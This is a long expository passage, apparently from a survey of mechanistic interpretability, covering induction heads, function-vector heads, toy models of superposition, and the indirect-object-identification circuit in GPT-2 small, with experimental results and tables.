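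In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied tokens, meaning that attending to a token made that same token more likely to come next. But these heads could compare only the current token and an earlier one. Taking account of what came just before the earlier token requires a second layer.

### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

Suppose a two-layer model has read "lamp river nine lamp". The words have no natural connection, so only the repetition of "lamp" suggests that "river" comes next. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it:

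| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | nothing useful |
| 2 | river | the token before was "lamp" |
| 3 | nine | the token before was "river" |
| 4 | lamp | the token before was "nine" |

A head in the second layer, the induction head, then does the rest:

1. At position 4, it forms a query from the current token, "lamp".
2. It forms its keys from the information in the right-hand column, so the query matches position 2. It does not match position 1, although the token there is also "lamp".
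3. It attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the logit for "river".

If the next token is "river", the same steps predict "nine", so the model can repeat a sequence of any length. When there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. Every induction head also had mostly positive eigenvalues in both its QK and OV circuits, which supported the account. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have such eigenvalues, roughly because it maps a set of tokens to higher scores for the same set. The researchers later found a software bug in their diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram showed that two of the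 induction heads also used information from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model was somewhat more complex than they had first reported.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more exact test in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's follow-up paper. Redwood's researchers replaced the heads' attention scores in similar two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's benefit to the model remained. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the benefit. A simple rule for the induction head preserved about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row raised that to about 75%. The textbook description therefore captures most, but not all, of what an induction head does.

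### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it, even in large models. Their proposal included both literal copying and a looser version, in which a head finds something earlier in the prompt that is similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what came next.

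They studied 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the full-scale ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Because they could not yet trace circuits through MLP layers, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, as one that attends to the token that followed the earlier match and raises that token's logit. Heads that fit this definition may use different circuits. They had seen evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on that occurrence's position, and the induction head shifts the position forward by one.

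They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss, or prediction error, on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve. (The previous-token heads in Trott's Pythia models emerged slightly earlier in training.)

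Things that appear together need not cause each other. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once. They therefore tried to change when induction heads formed. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the position before:

$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

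where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models now developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents the timing of formation as causal evidence that a single trained model cannot give. Olsson and colleagues were more cautious about large models, where other mechanisms might also contribute or take over later in training.

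The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Small models with MLPs also got worse, but that result was harder to interpret because MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads. The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models, partly because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. Instead, they relied on the timing, the similarity of all their measurements across model sizes, and a few striking examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the strict copying definition also attended to the matching words between English, French and German sentences. Another helped classify pairs such as "purple frog" by finding earlier pairs of the same type, with about 65% of its attention on correct examples.

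Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later papers sometimes drop these distinctions. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, summarises the result as showing that ablation "wipes out most in-context learning", without saying in which models.

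### Function-vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to complete another example. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". An induction head that only copies tokens from the prompt can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had independently found another candidate mechanism. Certain heads produce a vector that represents the task, such as naming a country's capital, and adding this function vector to a model's activations can make it perform the task without examples. To identify these function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a new prompt so that its examples are useless, replace the head's output with the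 average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its induction score and by its function-vector score, and took the top 2% on each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of heads.

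This correlation could confound an ablation experiment, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without correcting for this overlap, and removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, as earlier studies had found. They then repeated the experiment but left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy seriously, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had mattered about equally.

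The correction protects function-vector heads, which tend to score highly on induction too, so it also protects some induction behaviour. The experiment shows that heads that *only* do induction contribute little to few-shot learning in larger models, but it can't rule out that induction plays a part in how function-vector heads work.

### A narrower claim

Yin and Steinhardt's results narrow the 2022 claim more than they refute it. Olsson and colleagues had described both meanings of in-context learning and chosen the loss difference because it was more general. They expected it to correlate on average with performance on specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. They did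 not test small attention-only models, so their results do not change the earlier finding about those models.

The results gave less support to the broader hypothesis about large models. The few-shot learning results contradict it, at least if "induction head" means a head that copies literally. Induction heads still mattered more for the loss difference, but by a smaller margin in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that this is evidence against strong universality, because the relative importance of the two mechanisms changes with scale. It also weakens the argument that large models probably work like small ones because their training curves look alike.

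In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three models built to the scale of a 3-billion-parameter transformer and trained on the same data. One was an ordinary transformer, one began with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the loss difference depended more on induction heads. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so the balance between the mechanisms depends on how a model is built as well as on its size. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

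Some tasks still depend heavily on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. Induction heads are also part of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Even copying may involve more than attention, though, which attention-only models could not show because they have no MLP layers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from eight small open models, then the MLP layer at the same depth, and found that the MLP's effect on a copying task was as large or larger.

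### Training a model not to copy

Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models had started out as induction heads, with high induction scores earlier in training. They never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. They suggested that learning induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

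Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the importance of this early stage by training a model with little incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens repeated an earlier pair, they ignored the model's error on the second token. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. They compared the resulting 1-billion-parameter model with one trained normally:

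| | Normal training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with very strong induction-style attention | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact, at 93.5%, so the reduction in training data was not responsible. The sudden improvement in the loss difference also disappeared, which suggests that this measure mostly tracks copying. But function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for few-shot tasks.

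This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need many strong induction heads to appear abruptly. It doesn't rule out the stepping-stone idea, because the training weakened induction without eliminating it. Accuracy was also low in both models, around 5% on translation. The main comparison used a single random seed, although two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter run showed similar trends.

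### Induction on something other than tokens

Recent work has made the distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads less clear. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". It describes a circuit that resembles an induction circuit, but whose heads pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and related these heads to function-vector heads.

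*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a similar connection in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. Earlier work had reported that function-vector heads largely overlap with "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA whatever the tokens are. Adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Accuracy still reached 65% when the symbolic induction heads were removed, and removing them made no difference on the pattern ABB. The function vector can therefore replace much of what these heads contribute, as one would expect if it carries their normal output.

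If that is right, part of the original hypothesis survives, since Olsson and colleagues had proposed heads that match and complete patterns at a more abstract level. But which heads count as function-vector heads depends on how researchers select them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked heads by the size of their outputs, with and without subtracting a baseline, and the two top-ten lists shared only five or six heads. Without the subtraction, the ranking favoured heads whose outputs were large for reasons unrelated to the task, and the vectors taken from those heads did not work at all on a task about capitals.

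## Toy models of superposition

Polysemantic neurons are common in vision networks and in MLP layers, which Anthropic's small transformers lacked. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of ResNet-50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Neuroscientists call the same pattern in brain cells mixed selectivity, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning back to 2016.

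Such neurons are puzzling because training might be expected to produce neurons that each respond to a single feature. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, so a network could process a feature with its own neuron without disturbing any other feature. Olah's group had proposed superposition as an explanation, but nobody had demonstrated it unambiguously in a neural network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did so using networks small enough to understand almost completely.

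A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition uses these extra directions, so activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. This interference does less harm when features are sparse (rarely active), and a nonlinear function can filter some of it out.

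### Squeezing features into fewer dimensions

The toy model takes a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, each of which stands for one feature. It compresses them into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Each column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

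$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the model shows where interference comes from:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum over $j$ is the interference from other features. If it is negative and feature $i$ is inactive, ReLU removes it, so it adds no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

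The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose that both are equally important, that each is either 0 or 1, and that there is no bias. The model could store one feature and drop the other, or it could store them in opposite directions, as $+1$ and $-1$. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, sharing the dimension gives these results:

| Input | Probability | Output | Squared error |
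|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | (0, 0) | 2 |

Sharing a dimension fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so its average loss is $2p^2$. Dropping a feature gives a loss of 1 whenever that feature is active, or $p$ on average. Sharing is therefore better when $p$ is below 1/2. Without ReLU, the input (1, 0) would give the output (1, −1), and the average loss from sharing would be $2p$, which is always worse than dropping a feature. Superposition therefore never lowers a linear model's loss, however sparse the features are.

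The choice also depends on importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$ and dropping the second gives a loss of $Ip$, so sharing is better only when $p$ is below $I/(1+I)$. For example, a feature that is one ninth as important as its partner should share the dimension only if the features are active less than a tenth of the time. If the second feature is much more important than the first, the model does better to drop the first.

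Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training models with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs in which each feature was active from 100% to 1%. The result resembles a phase diagram in physics, with one region where the model ignores the second feature, one where the two features share the dimension, and one where only the second feature uses it. The boundaries are mostly sharp and close to those the researchers calculated. Tom McGrath of DeepMind later solved this case exactly for models without biases. He found that when both features are common and important, there is another solution in which they have the same direction rather than opposite ones, so the model confuses them.

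### Antipodal pairs and polygons

With five features and two dimensions, the outcome again depends on sparsity. When the features are always active, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stores four as two antipodal (opposite) pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

To study larger models, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

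$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The top measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the bottom measures how much all the features, including $i$ itself, use its direction. In a triangle, each feature has two neighbours at 120 degrees, so $D_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$.

They then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Features could in principle have received any fraction of a dimension, but they clustered at a few values:

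| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The model divides its dimensions among many small groups like these, at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group. Antipodal pairs were the most stable arrangement and persisted over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected some of it was peculiar to their model.

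The basic results replicated well. Before publication, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research each reproduced parts of the work with their own code. Redwood also found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions, so its exact boundaries don't hold in general.

### From directions to neurons

This model's compressed layer has directions but no neurons. Rotating the layer and adjusting the weights to match would not change the model's output, so no single coordinate has a special meaning. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. One input normally needs two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 inputs.

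When inputs were often active, each neuron served a single feature. As inputs became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the model had both kinds of neuron, as InceptionV1 does. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. A person who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had one meaning. This could help explain why volunteers did so much worse on ResNet-50 when researchers replaced the photographs that produced the most extreme activations with ones that produced strong but less extreme activations.

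The model also fits the observation that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges detected in earlier layers. But researchers already knew about these patterns when they built the model, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful predictions would have been.

### What the model assumes

The main toy model makes some strong assumptions:

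- The researchers know every feature in advance.
- Each feature is a single number with its own direction.
- Features are sparse and, in most experiments, independent of each other.
- The network only has to rebuild its input, not compute anything from it.

The model nevertheless strongly influenced how researchers think about language models. Many came to see polysemantic neurons as a sign that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, presents superposition as the explanation for these neurons, provided that features are sparse and the network can tolerate some interference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes networks as compressed simulations of larger, sparser ones in which each neuron represents a single feature. If that is right, researchers should be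 able to recover the larger network's features, which is what sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to appear in real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has at least as many neurons as features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Random starting weights can make one neuron respond slightly to two unrelated features. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then preserve the combination. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

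Rotation can also make neurons respond to several features, even without superposition. Three features at right angles fit into three dimensions, but if their directions don't line up with the neurons, each neuron responds to several of them. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to establish superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that proving superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

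In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may reflect shared spelling. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "financial bank" may be responding to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that standard metrics cannot distinguish this from superposition. It attributes most of the overlap it measured to shared word forms and only a small remainder to superposition.

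### Features that occur together

Words and concepts do not occur independently. Elhage and colleagues ran a few small experiments with features that always appeared together. The model gave these features perpendicular directions when it had enough space, gave them neighbouring directions when it had less, and merged two features into a single direction when it had less still. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions.

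In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Each word counted as one feature, so the researchers still knew every feature, but the features were now correlated as words are in ordinary writing.

Interference was useful when words often appeared together. For example, overlap between the directions for "December" and "Christmas" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas" when both words were present. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of real passages that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and a negative bias prevented a false positive.

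This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If the model relies on ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction with a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the data vary mostly along $m$ directions, the model can store those directions, and the squared weights add up to only $m$. Weight decay, a training technique that pushes weights towards zero, therefore favours this arrangement. With 200 dimensions, related words, such as verbs or sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

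Earlier studies had found similar clusters in language models, whereas the toy model with independent features suggests that related features should be separated. The pentagons and antipodal pairs are therefore probably a poor guide to language models. Prieto and colleagues still found support for part of the older picture. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover 522 of the most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinear filtering that Elhage's group had described. Their network only rebuilds lists of words, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the clusters in language models have the same cause.

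### Circles and maps

In the same experiment, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in some language models. Prieto and colleagues traced the circle to correlations, since January appears more often with December and February than with August. Geometric structure can also arise without such correlations. The researchers also trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still arranged them as a map.

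The researchers attribute the map to the network representing two quantities, roughly latitude and longitude, rather than a separate feature for each city. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions for those quantities, and to 22% when they removed those directions and kept the rest.

Features are hard to count when the same representation can be described in more than one way. If a network arranges the months in a circle, a researcher could describe the circle as twelve overlapping features or as two coordinates that give a position on it. Whether the network counts as using superposition can therefore depend on which description the researcher chooses.

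### Computing in superposition

Storing features in overlapping directions is easier than computing with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a one-layer MLP that computes, with a small error, whether both features in each possible pair are active. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of problems, such designs need at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons to compute $m'$ features. A layer with $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2$ features, far fewer than the number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing them, which grows exponentially with $n$.

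These results concern what a network could do, not what training produces. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a small network trained on the pairwise task learned dense circuits, whereas the theoretical designs are sparse. The absolute-value network did learn to share neurons, but Elhage and colleagues could not measure how much extra computation this provided. Changing the sparsity also changes the task, so losses at different sparsities are not comparable.

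Braun and colleagues (2025) appeared to have a clearer example. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input. Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would give a loss of about 0.083 per feature, while their network reached about 0.06.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found another reason for the low loss. The network had a residual connection that carried the inputs past the neurons in overlapping directions, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. Correcting the leak became part of the task, which was in effect

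$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the mixing. The network's advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a point, and disappeared when the researchers removed it. When they moved a trained network to the task without mixing, its loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher. The network had mostly learned to exploit an accident in the set-up.

LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, an index of forum posts on this subject, lists a more successful follow-up from July 2026. The follow-up removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors so heavily that ignoring half the functions is a bad strategy. The network computed all 100 about equally well, using a different combination of five to seven neurons for each input. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition,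 but in this set-up it did so only when the loss penalized large errors heavily. Language models are trained on a different loss, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they do the same.

### Evidence from language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a version of the toy model to explain why wider language models make better predictions. They gave features unequal frequencies, like those of words, and used weight decay to control how many features the model represented. When it represented only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred, but when it represented nearly all of them, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, across a wide range of frequency patterns. This is because when many directions share $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about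 $1/m$.

The researchers then examined four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used the model's final matrix, which has one row per token, as the set of directions. The squared overlaps between rows shrank roughly as $1/m$. To compare losses, they fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

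where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The exponent $\alpha$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. A calculation from published results on another family, Chinchilla, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

This is some of the most direct evidence from full-sized models, but it is weaker than it might seem. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The more informative finding is that the models represent rare tokens instead of dropping them. The agreement on loss is indirect evidence, because wider models usually also have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute to the loss and suggest that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately.

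Liu and colleagues' results on weight decay seem to conflict with those of Prieto and colleagues. In Liu's toy model, strong weight decay makes the network drop features, while in Prieto's it tends to make related features overlap. The results probably differ because Liu's features are independent, so the network can't use the other features in an input to recover a weakly represented one.

Tokens are also the easy case, because anyone can count them. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model's middle layers, such as whether a passage is about music. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of features from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. The estimate agreed well with the known answer in toy models, and the method found almost no superposition in networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The researchers also applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language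 model, but the estimate can't be checked there because the true number of features is unknown. It also depends on the autoencoder having found the right features.

Superposition would make both a network's neurons and its weights hard to interpret. If two features have overlapping directions, the weights can seem to connect them even though the network doesn't use one to compute the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than only on a particular example. Olah's group had avoided most of this problem in InceptionV1 by tracing circuits between neurons that each seemed to have one meaning.

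## GPT-2 small and the circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, traced their circuit through whole attention heads, which avoided the problems caused by superposition. GPT-2 small suited this approach because it can complete ordinary sentences but has only 144 heads, few enough to test one at a time. It has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 124 million parameters in total (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). The weights are public, so anyone can download the network and check published claims about it.

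Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, Mary, who receives the drink, rather than the subject, John. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since other words could also come next.

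A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers claimed that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### Working backwards from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it. If the answer changes, the head may have affected the logits directly or only through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities:

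1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, taking one head's output from the other version and holding every other head at its original output.
3. Save what a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query, gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only that receiver, and measure how far the gap between the two names' logits falls.

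The researchers started with the logits as the receiver, which showed them the heads that write the answer. They then made those heads the receivers to find what they depend on, and continued back towards the input. This produced seven classes of head, listed here in roughly the order in which the model uses them:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the token before was "John" |
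| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
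| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little normally, but help to output "Mary" if the name movers are removed |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which are numbered by layer and then by head, both counted from zero. Their attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

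The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid ("John") or which place in the sentence to avoid. The researchers separated these two signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts and measuring the logit gap, where a negative number means that the model preferred "John":

| Signal about the name | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
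| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal makes the model choose the wrong name, but reversing the name signal does not. GPT-2 small therefore relies mainly on the position signal, a pointer to where the repeated name first appeared. The duplicate-token and induction heads produce this pointer. This role was unexpected for induction heads, which in Anthropic's small transformers raised the logit of the token they attended to. Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads produce the pointer. They also found the attention patterns of one duplicate-token head and two induction heads hard to interpret, and labelled them "fuzzy".

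### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% comes from a test that removed only attention heads and left every MLP layer in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of them made the model score the wrong name higher, with a gap of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task alone, and the paper does not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

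Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If it does, then removing the same heads from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$ should have the same effect. Writing $F$ for the average logit gap, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. There are too many sets to try them all. The difference was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of head. However, when the researchers searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found some with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing from the circuit.

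Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too would make a noticeable difference. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient, since the smallest effects were only around 1% of the original gap.

The paper also compares the circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three fuzzy heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, while the published circuit came within 0.46, so faithfulness alone would favour the worse explanation. Removing heads at random showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found large failures in both circuits.

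The size of the circuit also depends on what researchers require of it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* looked for the smallest set of heads that passed its own sufficiency test on this task, and three were enough in GPT-2 small.

### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate. The researchers took the eight heads with the largest effects that were not already in another class and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to the wrong name.

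This became the first known example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for the removal of an earlier part. Self-repair is a problem for ablation in general, because a researcher who removes a head and sees little change might conclude that the head was unimportant when another head has compensated for its removal.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be the cause, but they did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could train GPT-2 to work even when components are missing.

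### Heads that push against the right answer

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and make the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model avoid overconfident predictions, because training heavily penalises confident wrong ones.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of on one task. They found that it corrects a common mistake, in which earlier layers predict a word because it has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", since words that have appeared once often appear again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, the word that earlier layers predict happens to be right, so the same behaviour lowers the logit of the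 correct answer.

The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it was the same token.

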